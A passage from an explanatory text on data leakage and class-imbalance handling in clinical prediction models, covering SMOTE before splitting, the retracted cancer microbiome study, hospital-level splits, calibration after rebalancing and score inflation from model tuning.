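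Developers can search for near-duplicates by measuring how similar each test case is to its closest match in the training set. Copies of the same sample should be removed. It is better to keep cases that are merely similar, because deleting them would leave a test set of unusual patients, and to report the score separately for each level of similarity, as Khang and colleagues recommend. If the score is high only among the closest matches, the model has probably memorised training cases.

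### Features from the future

To catch features recorded after the outcome, the developer has to specify when the model will make its prediction, then check that each value already existed in its current form at that time.

Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical, endoscopic, and pathological features of synchronous multiple early-stage colorectal cancer*, were unusually careful to avoid leakage. Their model estimates, during a colonoscopy, whether a patient with one early bowel cancer has a second. When a patient had several cancers, the researchers treated the largest one visible through the endoscope as the main one, rather than the one that had invaded the bowel wall most deeply, because a pathologist can compare depths only after all the cancers have been removed.

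Even so, some values were recorded after the moment of prediction. The size of the main cancer was measured on the removed specimen, and the count of benign polyps included only those a pathologist had confirmed. A doctor using the model during the procedure would have only estimates of both. Counting every polyp also requires inspecting the whole colon, and by then the doctor would probably have found any visible second cancer. The effect on the score may well be small, but a reader could find the problem only in the description of how each value was measured, not in a list of feature names.

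### Near-perfect scores from random numbers

Leakage can happen even when the records are unrelated and no feature looks suspicious. Suppose a researcher has 5,000 measurements for each of 50 patients, 25 of whom are ill, and every measurement is a random number. No model can do better than an AUROC of 0.5 on new patients. The researcher ranks the measurements by how well they separate the ill patients from the rest, using all 50 patients, then keeps the best 100 and cross-validates a classifier on those alone.

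With so few patients, about 100 of the 5,000 measurements will by chance have an AUROC of at least 0.69, or at most 0.31, which is just as useful once the measurement's sign is flipped. On average, these measurements differ between ill and healthy patients by about 0.8 standard deviations. If the classifier adds up all 100, with the signs flipped where needed, the difference grows a hundredfold, to 80, but the random scatter grows only tenfold because independent errors partly cancel. The total therefore separates the two groups by about 8 standard deviations, and the classifier is almost always right.

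Cross-validation does not reveal this error, because the held-out patients' data were already used to choose the measurements. Ambroise and McLachlan pointed out the error in gene-expression research in 2002, and Hastie and colleagues demonstrate it with random features in a statistics textbook. Repeating the selection in every round of cross-validation, using only that round's training patients, corrects it. Because the measurements here are random numbers, they then have no predictive value in the held-out patients, and the AUROC returns to about 0.5.

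### Oversampling before the split

When an outcome is rare, developers often add artificial cases of it to the data. The usual method, SMOTE, takes a patient x from the rare group and one of that patient's nearest neighbours x′ in the same group, and creates a new case between them:

x_new = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ a random number between 0 and 1.

Adding artificial cases to balance the data also affects the predicted risks, but it causes a leak when the developer does it before splitting the data. Some artificial cases in the training set then closely resemble real patients in the test set, while others end up in the test set and closely resemble the training patients they were generated from. In the preterm collection, balancing the 38 preterm recordings against the 262 others takes 224 artificial cases, so about 85% of the preterm cases in a test set drawn afterwards would be artificial.

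Vandewiele and colleagues first tested this on 10,000 generated cases, each with five random features, and labelled a random 10% as positive. A classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before the split, 0.48 when they applied it after, and 0.49 without it.

Vandewiele and colleagues then examined eleven of the 24 preterm-birth studies in which they suspected the data had been oversampled before the split. Seven had reported AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.99, and four had reported accuracies between 83% and 97%. Predicting a full-term birth for everyone would be right 87% of the time. When they rebuilt all eleven methods and oversampled before the split, they came close to the published figures. When they oversampled after it, the AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.62. The evidence is indirect, because they worked from the published descriptions and had to fill in missing details.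 But they filled them in as favourably as they could, and still could not approach the published scores without the leak.

A reader can sometimes spot such a problem from the published scores alone. With 38 preterm recordings, the overall sensitivity must be a multiple of 1/38. Detecting 36 of them gives 0.947 and detecting 37 gives 0.974, so a reported sensitivity of 0.96 cannot come from the real recordings. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) applies this kind of check to the preterm collection. If a paper reports scores averaged over several test parts but not how the rare cases were divided among them, the checker has to try every possible division. Passing the check doesn't prove that the method was sound, since leaked scores can also be arithmetically possible.

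Oversampling before splitting the data can be almost harmless. Zeng and colleagues deliberately made this mistake with their data on 1,081 patients, 47 of whom had a second cancer. It gave an average AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.780 when they oversampled correctly, within the training part of each split.

Zeng and colleagues do not explain why the difference was so small, but the type of model is a likely reason. They used a form of logistic regression with four predictors, which has too few weights to store details of individual patients. Many of the preterm studies used flexible methods such as random forests and neural networks, which can fit small regions of the data closely, so an artificial case near a test patient reveals that patient's label. A reviewer who finds this mistake knows that the score is unreliable, but must rerun the analysis in the right order to find out how much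 it is off.

### Scaling, missing values and batch correction

Other preparation steps also use the test patients if the developer runs them on all the data. Scaling a blood test, for example, means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. In a large dataset, including the test patients barely changes either number. Filling in missing values needs more care, because the estimate often uses other features or even the outcome. In the colorectal study, a stool test result was missing for 23% of patients with a second cancer and 11% of the others. When Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of oversampling, they estimated the missing values in each test part with a model fitted only to the corresponding training part.

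The danger is greater with batch correction, which tries to remove differences between laboratories, machines or dates. If one laboratory handled mostly one disease, correcting for the laboratory also corrects for the disease, and this can add information about the diagnosis to the data. This appears to have happened in a prominent recent cancer study.

### The cancer microbiome

Poore and colleagues searched The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large archive of sequenced tumours, for traces of microbes, and published the results in *Nature* in March 2020 as *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*. Sequencing machines read genetic material in short fragments, called reads. The researchers set aside the reads that matched the human genome and compared the rest with a database of about 60,000 microbial genomes. In 18,116 samples from 33 types of cancer, they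 reported distinctive mixtures of microbes in the tissue and blood of most major types, and suggested using them for a blood test. Most of their models were 95 to 100% accurate. According to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024), the study had been cited 610 times and was key to the founding of a biotechnology company, Micronoma.

Some of the microbes were odd. The most important one for recognising an adrenal cancer was Hepandensovirus, which infects shrimp. In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023), Gihawi, Ge and colleagues reanalysed the data and found two separate errors.

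The first problem was that most of the "microbial" reads were human. Filtering out human reads by matching them to the human genome is imperfect, and in the three cancer types that Gihawi and colleagues examined, an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample remained. Many of the microbial genomes in the database were unfinished drafts, which often contain stray pieces of human DNA. The database did not include the human genome itself, so a human read that matched one of these pieces was counted as microbial. For bladder cancer, Poore and colleagues had reported an average of 560,000 reads per sample from the bacterium Streptococcus, but the reanalysis found 36.

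This error made the counts wrong, but it doesn't explain how models could use a microbe that was absent. Hepandensovirus had a raw count of zero in all but one of 17,625 samples. The second error arose when Poore and colleagues tried to remove differences between sequencing centres by processing the counts with Voom-SNM, a method designed for gene-expression data. The method turned the zeros into other numbers that depended on the type of cancer. Of the 79 adrenal tumours, 71 received the same value, 3.078874655. Only 77 of all the other samples had a value that low or lower. A single threshold could therefore pick out 90% of the adrenal tumours with very few false alarms.

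Gihawi and colleagues then selected 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes for which every raw count was zero, replaced each zero with its processed value, and trained classifiers with the original study's code. Although the raw counts contained no information, the classifiers had a median sensitivity of 94% and a median specificity of 90% across 32 types of cancer, and 14 did at least as well as the published versions.

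Gihawi and colleagues could not identify the exact step at which information about cancer type entered the numbers. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, point to the uneven distribution of cancers among the sequencing centres. Ten types came exclusively from the University of North Carolina, and another centre sequenced only four types. A correction that shifts every value from one centre by a certain amount also shifts every value, including the zeros, for the cancers found only there.

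Splitting the data before correcting it would not necessarily have prevented this. A developer could estimate each centre's correction from the training samples alone, apply it to the test samples and still leave the same artefact in both sets. When centre and disease overlap this much, it is safer to compare cancers within a single centre that handled several.

The original team made that comparison in their reply, *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). Within individual centres, models trained on raw and on corrected counts had equivalent AUROCs and relied on similar microbes. The team also stated that they had never given the correction method the cancer types. They found human DNA in only about 1% of the genomes in their database, and removing every affected group of microbes made little difference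 to the models. They argued that read counts were lower in the reanalysis mainly because Gihawi and colleagues had used a more complete human genome, published after the 2020 study. When they repeated the work with that genome and their critics' database, they still found differences between cancers.

The comparison within centres is the strongest part of this reply, because it shows that the models did not need the correction to tell cancers apart. It does not show that the signal came from microbes or explain why a table of zeros could identify 32 cancers. The figure of 1% is also less reassuring than it sounds. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* that the stray human pieces are usually sequences repeated many times throughout the human genome, so a single piece in one bacterial genome can attract hundreds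 of thousands of reads. Sepich-Poore and colleagues' own more sensitive search tool also found twice as many contaminated genomes in one of their original databases, 229 instead of 114. The newer human genome lowered the counts because it matched human reads that the older one had missed, and those reads were never good evidence of bacteria.

*Nature* retracted the study on June 26, 2024, after outside experts reviewed the criticism and the reply. According to the notice, which Retraction Watch reproduced, some of the findings were affected and the conclusions based on them were no longer supported. All the authors agreed to the retraction. Rob Knight, who led the work, still maintained that its major conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review.

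Later work has mostly gone against those conclusions. Ge and colleagues extended the reanalysis to 5,734 samples from 25 types of cancer. Half of the earlier counts they compared were at least 56 times too high, and they found no evidence of a community of microbes in any of the cancers. Their method could still detect real infections, and found more than 1,000 reads from human papillomavirus, the known cause of most cervical cancers, in 50 of 64 cervical tumours. In *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer* (2025), Gihawi, Wood, Clark and colleagues examined 8,908 patients from a separate British dataset and found that only colorectal tumours had clearly distinct microbes. Some dispute remains about how many other tumours contain microbes. *The new microbiome on the block* (2025) cites decades of experiments as evidence for microbes in at least a few tumour types.

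The leak also spread to more than a dozen other studies that reused the published counts. Even researchers who split their own data correctly started from values that contained the answer. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one of these studies, on predicting survival and drug response, because they could not reproduce their results with an updated method (*Retraction Note*). Anyone who downloads processed data therefore needs to know how the original researchers processed them, and should go back to the raw values if possible.

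### Splitting by hospital

TCGA also contains thousands of digital images of stained tumour tissue from many hospitals. Hospitals differ in how they preserve, stain and scan tissue, and in which patients they treat. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell which hospital had supplied an image. Across six types of cancer, the average AUROC was between 0.964 and 0.998. Standardising the colours lowered it, but it stayed above 0.85 with every method they tried.

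If the outcome also varies between hospitals, as many outcomes did in this archive, a network can use the hospital as a shortcut. A random split will not reveal this, as in the two-hospital example. The remedy is to test the network on hospitals it did not train on.

With many hospitals, the developer can use cross-validation and keep all the patients from one hospital in the same part. Howard and colleagues call this preserved-site cross-validation. The difficulty is balance. If hospitals go into parts at random, one part may end up with nearly all the patients who have a given mutation. Howard and colleagues therefore let an optimisation program assign the hospitals. One way to write the problem is to choose the assignment that makes

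Σ (n_kc − N_c/K)²

as small as possible, where K is the number of parts, N_c is the total number of patients with outcome c, and n_kc is how many of them are in part k. The sum runs over all parts and outcomes. It is zero when every part has an equal share of each outcome. The program found a perfectly balanced assignment for 32 of the 58 characteristics that they tried to predict, and serious imbalances remained for 7.

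The AUROC was on average 0.069 lower with this method than with ordinary cross-validation, with results ranging from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. Of the 56 characteristics that the networks could predict under ordinary cross-validation, 20 were no longer detectable with this method.

| Characteristic | Ordinary split | Split by hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
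| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Mucinous tumour type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Accuracy generally fell less for characteristics that pathologists can see under a microscope. The networks recognised the grade of kidney tumours and the oestrogen-receptor status of breast tumours almost as well with the hospital split as with the ordinary split. There was further evidence that networks used a shortcut to predict ancestry in breast cancer. The University of Chicago was the only hospital where most of the breast cancer samples came from patients of African ancestry. Networks trained with the ordinary split misclassified its patients of European ancestry as having African ancestry more often than networks trained with the hospital split did.

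Part of the drop may have other causes. Some of the mutations were rare, so their scores vary a lot by chance. Splitting by hospital can also hide a real biological association if it occurs at only one hospital. When a few hospitals supply most of the data, there is no good way to divide them. For one genetic marker in colorectal cancer, a single part contained more than three-quarters of the patients. The method also cannot detect a flaw shared by all the hospitals in an archive, because that requires patients from outside the archive. It is most useful as an easy early check. In the study by Howard and colleagues, two colorectal markers, BRAF mutation and microsatellite instability, could still be predicted when the data were split by hospital. Other researchers had already confirmed both in outside patients.

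### A checklist, in order

Developers can follow these steps as they build a model. Reviewers can look for them in a methods section and ask about any that are missing.

1. **Fix the moment of prediction.** For each feature, write down when and how someone measured it, and drop any that would not exist yet. Be suspicious of treatments, pathology results and anything confirmed later.
2. **Trace processed data back to the raw values.** If another group has already normalised or corrected the data, find out which variables it used.
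3. **Link the records.** Give each record a patient number and a hospital, and search for copies and near-copies across all the datasets.
4. **Tabulate the outcome by hospital and batch.** If a batch contains only one outcome, no correction can reliably separate the two.
5. **Split before any other calculation.** Keep each patient on one side. If the outcome varies between hospitals, keep each hospital on one side too. Only then cut recordings into segments or slides into tiles.
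6. **Fit every preparation step on the training part.** This covers filling in missing values, scaling and feature selection. In cross-validation, repeat all of them in every round. A paper that describes feature selection first and cross-validation second has probably leaked.
7. **Oversample last, and only the training part.** The test set should have the same share of rare cases as the original data. If a paper reports an evenly balanced test set from an unbalanced dataset, ask where the extra cases came from.
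8. **Check the effect of any batch correction.** Look for features that were constant before it and predict the outcome after it.
9. **Check the arithmetic.** The numbers of patients should add up, and the reported sensitivity and specificity should be possible with that many real cases.
10. **If a step is out of order, rerun the analysis.** Report the scores from both versions, because the difference may be 0.003 or it may be nearly everything.

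## Handling rare outcomes in training and measurement

Many of the diseases that doctors most want to catch early are rare among the people they test. This rarity can make a useless model look excellent, even when the data are well sourced and correctly split. Developers often respond by balancing the training data so that ill and healthy patients are equally common, but this usually makes the predicted risks wrong.

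Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people and 100 of them (1%) have the disease. A model that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate, while a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% is only 90% accurate. The test finds 90 of the 100 ill people but also flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so only 90 of its 1,080 positive results are correct, about 8%. If half of the 10,000 people were ill, 90% of its positive results would be correct. The share of positive results that are correct is called the positive predictive value in medical papers and precision in machine-learning papers.

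| Share of people who are ill | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Matthews correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 90% | 50% | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 90% | 8% | 0.15 | 0.26 |

The test is the same in every row. A developer who measures precision on an artificially balanced test set will report the figure in the top row, but a screening clinic will see precision close to the figure in the bottom row.

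### What F1 and the Matthews correlation measure

F1 combines precision with sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall. With TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The F1 formula does not include true negatives, so the score depends on which outcome the developer calls positive. In the screening example, the model that calls everyone healthy has an F1 of 0 if "positive" means ill and 0.995 if it means healthy.

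The Matthews correlation is the correlation φ between the model's calls and the truth, the same measure used earlier for device and disease. It uses all four counts, including true negatives, and stays the same if the developer swaps which outcome counts as positive. It is 1 for perfect calls and about 0 for random guesses. Like F1, it falls as the disease becomes rarer, so neither score is fair for comparing results between datasets with different prevalences. Both also depend on the threshold.

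Published studies can confuse which outcome is positive. In *Evaluating machine learning algorithms to Predict 30-day Unplanned REadmission (PURE)*, Welvaars, van den Bekerom and colleagues (2023) predicted which urology patients would have to return to hospital within 30 days. They report a sensitivity of 86%, a specificity of 57% and a positive predictive value of 95% for their final model, and they interpret positive predictions as readmissions. But only 10% of patients were readmitted, so that sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 18%. The published figures are consistent if "positive" means that the patient did not return. In that case, the model caught 57% of readmissions, and 31% of its readmission warnings were correct.

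### The dispute over precision-recall area

A precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity at every threshold, and the area under it (AUPRC) summarises the curve in one number. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence, but an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence, so even a poor model can have a high AUPRC when the outcome is common. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUPRC of 0.97 for a model of survival in sepsis, with an AUROC of only 0.70. Since 92.6% of the patients survived, guessing would have given an AUPRC of about 0.93.

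Textbooks and papers commonly advise developers to prefer AUPRC when the outcome is rare, because AUROC can be too reassuring. In the same study, 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, and a model for finding it reached an AUROC of 0.83 and an AUPRC of 0.13. The low AUPRC better reflects that most of the people the model flags will not have diabetes.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the advice is wrong as a rule for choosing between models. They rewrite the two areas as

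AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / F(t)]

where π is the prevalence, t is the score of a randomly chosen ill patient, FPR(t) is the share of healthy people who score above t, F(t) is the share of all people who score above t, and E is the average over ill patients. The prevalence is the same for every model tested on a dataset, so what matters is the division by F(t). Near the top of the ranking F(t) is tiny, and a false positive there costs far more than one lower down.

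Suppose a model ranks 100 patients by risk, and the two ill ones are in 2nd and 50th place. The AUROC is 0.75, and the AUPRC, calculated as the average precision at each ill patient, is 0.27. Moving either ill patient up one place raises the AUROC by 0.005. The AUPRC nearly doubles, to 0.52, if the patient in 2nd place moves up, but stays at 0.27 if the patient in 50th place does.

Whether the top of the ranking should get this extra weight depends on the task, not on how rare the outcome is. A drug developer who can afford to test only the most promising molecules needs the top-ranked ones to be good candidates, so AUPRC is a suitable metric. In cancer screening, the serious mistakes are low scores for ill patients, and AUPRC gives those mistakes the least weight.

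AUPRC can also favour groups in which the disease is more common, because their members fill the top of the ranking. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly made small random changes to the ranking, keeping whichever version scored best. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while selecting by AUPRC improved it in the higher-prevalence group and worsened it in the other. Experiments on four real datasets gave mixed results where the groups had similar prevalences, and showed a mild effect in the predicted direction where prevalences differed more. The proof behind the prediction assumes perfect calibration in the lower-prevalence group, which real models lack.

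McDermott and colleagues found 424 publications that repeat the common advice to compare models by the area under the precision-recall curve, rather than AUROC, when the outcome is rare. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The paper cited most often argues that the precision-recall curve can be more informative for a rare outcome, which is a different and more defensible claim. A doctor can use the curve to see what share of alarms will be false, or ask for the precision at the threshold in use. AUROC is the safer default for comparing models before anyone has decided how to use them, although it also counts improvements at thresholds that no clinic would choose.

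### Why a model flags nobody

Much of the worry about rare outcomes comes from the default classification threshold of 50% in software. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) trained logistic regression models on simulated data with a prevalence of 1%. At the default threshold, the median sensitivity was 0% and the median specificity 100%. This was not a fault in the models, because a well-calibrated model will give hardly anyone a risk above 50% when only 1% of patients are ill.

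The threshold should depend on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk of at least 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, which may be reasonable if the disease is dangerous and the treatment is mild.

Researchers sometimes discard models because they perform poorly at the default classification threshold. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction for High Health Care Utilizers* describes a diabetes registry study in which random oversampling left the AUROC about the same. The researchers still dropped the models trained without oversampling because these classified almost every patient as negative. *Stage-specific machine learning prediction of cumulative live birth* calls models with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77 "effectively useless" because they detected fewer than 30% of live births, and attributes the poor detection to uncorrected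 class imbalance. In both studies, a lower threshold would have raised the sensitivity without retraining.

### What balancing does to the predicted risks

Developers have four common ways to balance the classes. In a dataset of 1,000 patients, 20 of whom are ill, random undersampling discards 960 of the healthy patients, which leaves 20 of each. Random oversampling copies ill patients until there are 980 of them. SMOTE reaches the same number by adding artificial ill patients, each placed between two real ones. Class weights leave the data unchanged and multiply the loss for every ill patient, here by 49.

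Some developers overlook that giving rare events more weight in training has much the same effect as oversampling them, which means adding copies. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* rejects oversampling because it distorts the base rate, then gives each rare event a weight of about 22. That weight shifts the predicted risks just as 22 copies of each event would.

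Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. For a patient with features x,

odds of disease = π/(1 − π) × P(x | ill)/P(x | healthy).

The first factor is the odds of disease in the training data. The second measures how much more typical the patient's features are of ill people than of healthy ones. Random resampling to equal numbers changes the first factor to 1 and leaves the second alone. A model trained on balanced data therefore reports

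balanced odds = true odds × (1 − π)/π.

At a prevalence of 2%, the multiplier is 49. A patient with a true risk of 5% has odds of 1 to 19, or 0.053. Multiplying by 49 gives odds of 2.58, so the model predicts a risk of 72%. For a patient at the average risk of 2%, it predicts 50%.

Balancing raises every patient's predicted odds by the same factor, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. A threshold of 50% on the balanced model selects the same patients as a threshold of 2% on the original one. In theory, balancing therefore has the same effect as moving the threshold to the prevalence, except that it also makes the risk estimates too high.

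The inverse correction turns a reported risk q back into a true one:

p = πq / (πq + (1 − π)(1 − q)).

With π = 0.02 and q = 0.72, this gives 5%. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, tested such a correction in simulations and on data from a stroke trial. The corrected models were generally better calibrated than the uncorrected ones and ranked patients equally well. Milder rebalancing causes less distortion. If the developer stops at one ill patient for every four healthy ones, the multiplier is 49/4, and a true risk of 5% becomes 39%.

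The formula does not fit SMOTE exactly, because artificial patients also change the second factor. Balancing the numbers of ill and healthy patients does not remove a shortcut either. In the two-hospital example, 89% of the patients with pneumonia came from hospital A, compared with 39% of the others. Copying the pneumonia patients until the classes are equal leaves both percentages unchanged, but the correlation between hospital and disease rises from 0.42 to 0.52. The hospital marker then saves about 0.21 bits per picture instead of 0.14, so training favours the marker more strongly.

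### Brier score, calibration intercept and slope

Such a distortion can show up in three measures. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, but a low score means little by itself when the outcome is rare. A model that assigns every patient a risk equal to the prevalence, π, has a Brier score of π(1 − π), which is only 0.02 at a prevalence of 2%. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* compares its results with this baseline. Its best model had a Brier score of 0.085, slightly worse than the 0.083 from assigning every patient the same risk.

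The calibration intercept is the amount to add to the logarithm of every patient's predicted odds (the log-odds) to make the predictions right on average. It should be 0, and a negative value means that the predicted risks are too high. For instance, an intercept of −2.08 means that the predicted odds are about eight times too high. The calibration slope is the number to multiply the log-odds by to give them the right spread. It should be 1, and a slope below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones are too low.

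If the derivation above is right, balancing should produce an intercept close to −ln((1 − π)/π), which is −4.6 at a prevalence of 1%, −2.2 at 10% and −0.8 at 30%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found median intercepts of −4.5 or lower, −2.1 or lower and −0.7 or lower at those prevalences. Balancing never raised the median AUROC. Undersampling did the most damage to the ranking when there were few patients. With 2,500 patients and a prevalence of 1%, it left about 25 ill and 25 healthy patients to fit a model with up to 24 predictors.

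They also trained models to recognise ovarian cancer in 2,695 women, 19% of whom had malignant tumours. With a 50% risk threshold, ordinary logistic regression had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96%. Balancing the data, or lowering the threshold to 19%, gave sensitivities of 69 to 75% and specificities of 74 to 78%. But the balanced models overestimated risk so much that referring every woman with a predicted risk of 30% or more would have done more harm than good, by the usual weighing of missed cancers against unnecessary referrals.

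These results concerned only logistic regression. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2025) extended the simulations to a variety of machine-learning methods in *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models*. In every scenario, the models trained without a correction were at least as well calibrated as those trained with one. Recalibrating the models trained with a correction did not always fix their calibration.

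### Ten real datasets

Simulated data may be tidier than hospital data, so Andersen and colleagues ran the comparison on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. The outcomes ranged from low blood sugar in intensive care (1.9% of measurements) to diabetes (35% of patients). The team invited the developers of several published models to retrain their models, changing only the class balance of the training data. The test data kept their original balance.

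Across all datasets and models, random oversampling lowered the AUROC by a median of 0.002, undersampling by 0.004 and SMOTE by 0.01. The Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method.

| Task and model | Training data | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration intercept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coronary artery disease (11.1%), logistic regression | Original | 0.76 | 0.089 | 0.05 |
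| | Oversampled | 0.76 | 0.201 | −2.08 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes (4.0%), boosted trees | Original | 0.83 | 0.027 | −0.20 |
| | Oversampled | 0.83 | 0.162 | −3.27 |
| | SMOTE | 0.82 | 0.043 | −1.81 |
| Low blood sugar (1.9%), random forest | Original | 0.88 | 0.016 | −2.73 |
| | Undersampled | 0.91 | 0.118 | −3.66 |

For coronary disease, the formula predicts an intercept of −2.08, which matches the observed value exactly. The oversampled model's Brier score of 0.201 is about twice the score from assigning every patient a risk of 11.1%. For diabetes, the formula predicts −3.18, which is close to the result of random oversampling but far from that of SMOTE. Applying the inverse correction to the SMOTE model would make the risks too low. Someone who has used SMOTE should instead re-estimate the intercept and slope on real patients who were not used to train the model.

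Two details in the paper are reasons for caution. It reports a median fall in AUPRC of 0.1 for random over- and undersampling, but the individual results it lists typically differ by about 0.01. The model for cardiovascular death already had an intercept of −3.30 when trained on the "original" data, which is roughly what balancing would produce. That model may have been trained with class weights, in which case it is not a fair baseline.

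The one clear gain in AUROC came from undersampling in the blood-sugar data, and moving the threshold could not have produced it. Andersen and colleagues suggest that removing most of the normal readings changed how the forest's trees split the data. With so few positive cases, most trees may also have given many patients a risk of zero, leaving the forest unable to rank them. Undersampling would then improve the order at the bottom of the ranking, which would fit the fall in AUPRC from 0.22 to 0.19.

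### Studies that report large gains

Some studies find that balancing helps greatly. Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*, used the same 7,570 urology patients' records as the readmission study described above. With ADASYN, a method related to SMOTE, a random forest's AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.96 and its sensitivity from 8% to 91%.

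The researchers state that they resampled only the training set, but they also describe cross-validating on each resampled dataset, and their results suggest that the test folds were balanced too. After undersampling, the random forest had a precision of 74% at a sensitivity of 73%, with an AUROC of 0.83. In a balanced test set, that precision and sensitivity imply a specificity of 74%, which is consistent with the AUROC. At the true readmission rate of 10%, they would require a specificity of 97%, which would normally come with a far higher AUROC. If the specificity is 74%, about 24% of the warnings would be correct at the true readmission rate, compared with the reported 74%.

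Artificial patients in the test parts would also explain the rise in AUROC, as they did in the preterm-birth studies. Undersampling creates no artificial patients, and it raised the random forest's AUROC only from 0.82 to 0.83. Logistic regression gained nothing from SMOTE, just as the leak barely affected it in the colorectal study. The earlier urology study also trained its models on data rebalanced with SMOTE but left its test set untouched, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.82. The rise in sensitivity is probably real, but lowering the threshold would also have raised sensitivity.

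*Identification of acute kidney injury after non-cardiac surgery by machine learning* likewise reports that models trained on balanced data "considerably outperformed" the others. The measures used to score its final models include F1 and balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Both depend on the classification threshold, so at the default 50%, models trained on balanced data would score higher even if all the models ranked patients equally well.

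A fairer comparison keeps the test data at their natural balance and uses a separate threshold for each model. The developer uses validation data to choose the thresholds at which both models reach a given sensitivity, such as 90%, then compares their specificities on the test data. If the specificities are equal, balancing the training data has not improved performance at that sensitivity.

Zeng, Yusufujiang and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay*, tested models with and without SMOTE at a second hospital. The models predicted which stroke patients would arrive more than 4.5 hours after their symptoms began. In the training data, 81% of patients arrived that late, so balancing the data with SMOTE made the predicted risks too low instead of too high. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.774 and a Brier score of 0.122 without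 SMOTE, and 0.756 and 0.180 with it. Recalibrating the SMOTE model on patients from the second hospital lowered its Brier score to 0.123. Of the eight methods tested on the same selected features, five had a higher AUROC without SMOTE and three with it.

### When balancing is still defensible

The evidence against routine balancing is strong for tables of clinical measurements, but it has gaps. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues did not simulate outcomes rarer than 1%. Andersen and colleagues tested only full balancing and used no image datasets. At a prevalence of 1%, nearly three-quarters of random training batches of 32 images contain no ill patients. Showing a neural network images of ill patients more often may help it learn their features sooner. The comparison described above can test whether it does in a given case.

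Undersampling is also a reasonable way to save computing time. The intensive-care dataset had 3.7 million blood-sugar readings, and keeping all the low ones plus an equal number of normal ones would shrink it by 96%. Since the developer knows how many readings were dropped, the inverse correction can usually restore the risks, and a calibration check on untouched data shows whether it has. Poor calibration matters less if nobody will see the predicted risks, as when a radiologist uses the model only to decide which scans to read first. A better ranking on untouched test data is then enough to justify balancing the training data.

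Balancing a dataset cannot make up for having too few ill patients. *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets* advises researchers facing severe imbalance to review the dataset first and, if the rare group is very small, to collect more cases, redesign the study or label it exploratory. Duplicating the records of 25 patients still leaves data on only 25 people, and if most of them were scanned on the same machine, most of the duplicates will come from that machine too.

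## Tuning a model without inflating its score

Developers make many choices, such as whether to balance the data, by trying several options and keeping the one that scores best. That best score is usually too high, even if the data contain no leak and every option is sound.

Suppose a developer tries 50 settings of a model, and every one of them would reach an AUROC of 0.65 on an unlimited supply of new patients. The validation set has 60 patients with the disease and 60 without it, so each measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05, which is roughly how far it typically lands from the true value. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the luckiest of the 50 settings will on average score 2.25 standard errors too high:

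0.65 + 2.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.76.

The developer reports 0.76, but the model scores 0.65 on new patients. The expected best score would be 0.73 with 10 settings and 0.81 with 1,000. Even a short search is likely to mislead. Varma and Simon (2006) point out in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* that if each of K equally good settings has an even chance of looking better than it is, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1/2)^K, which is 97% for five settings.

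Real searches inflate the score less than this because the scores are correlated. Every setting is scored on the same validation patients, and neighbouring settings produce similar models. An unusually easy set of patients raises all the scores together, which gives no setting an advantage over the others. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.9, the expected best score would fall from 0.76 to about 0.69. When some settings really are better than others, the search will tend to find them, but the selected setting's score will still be too high on average.

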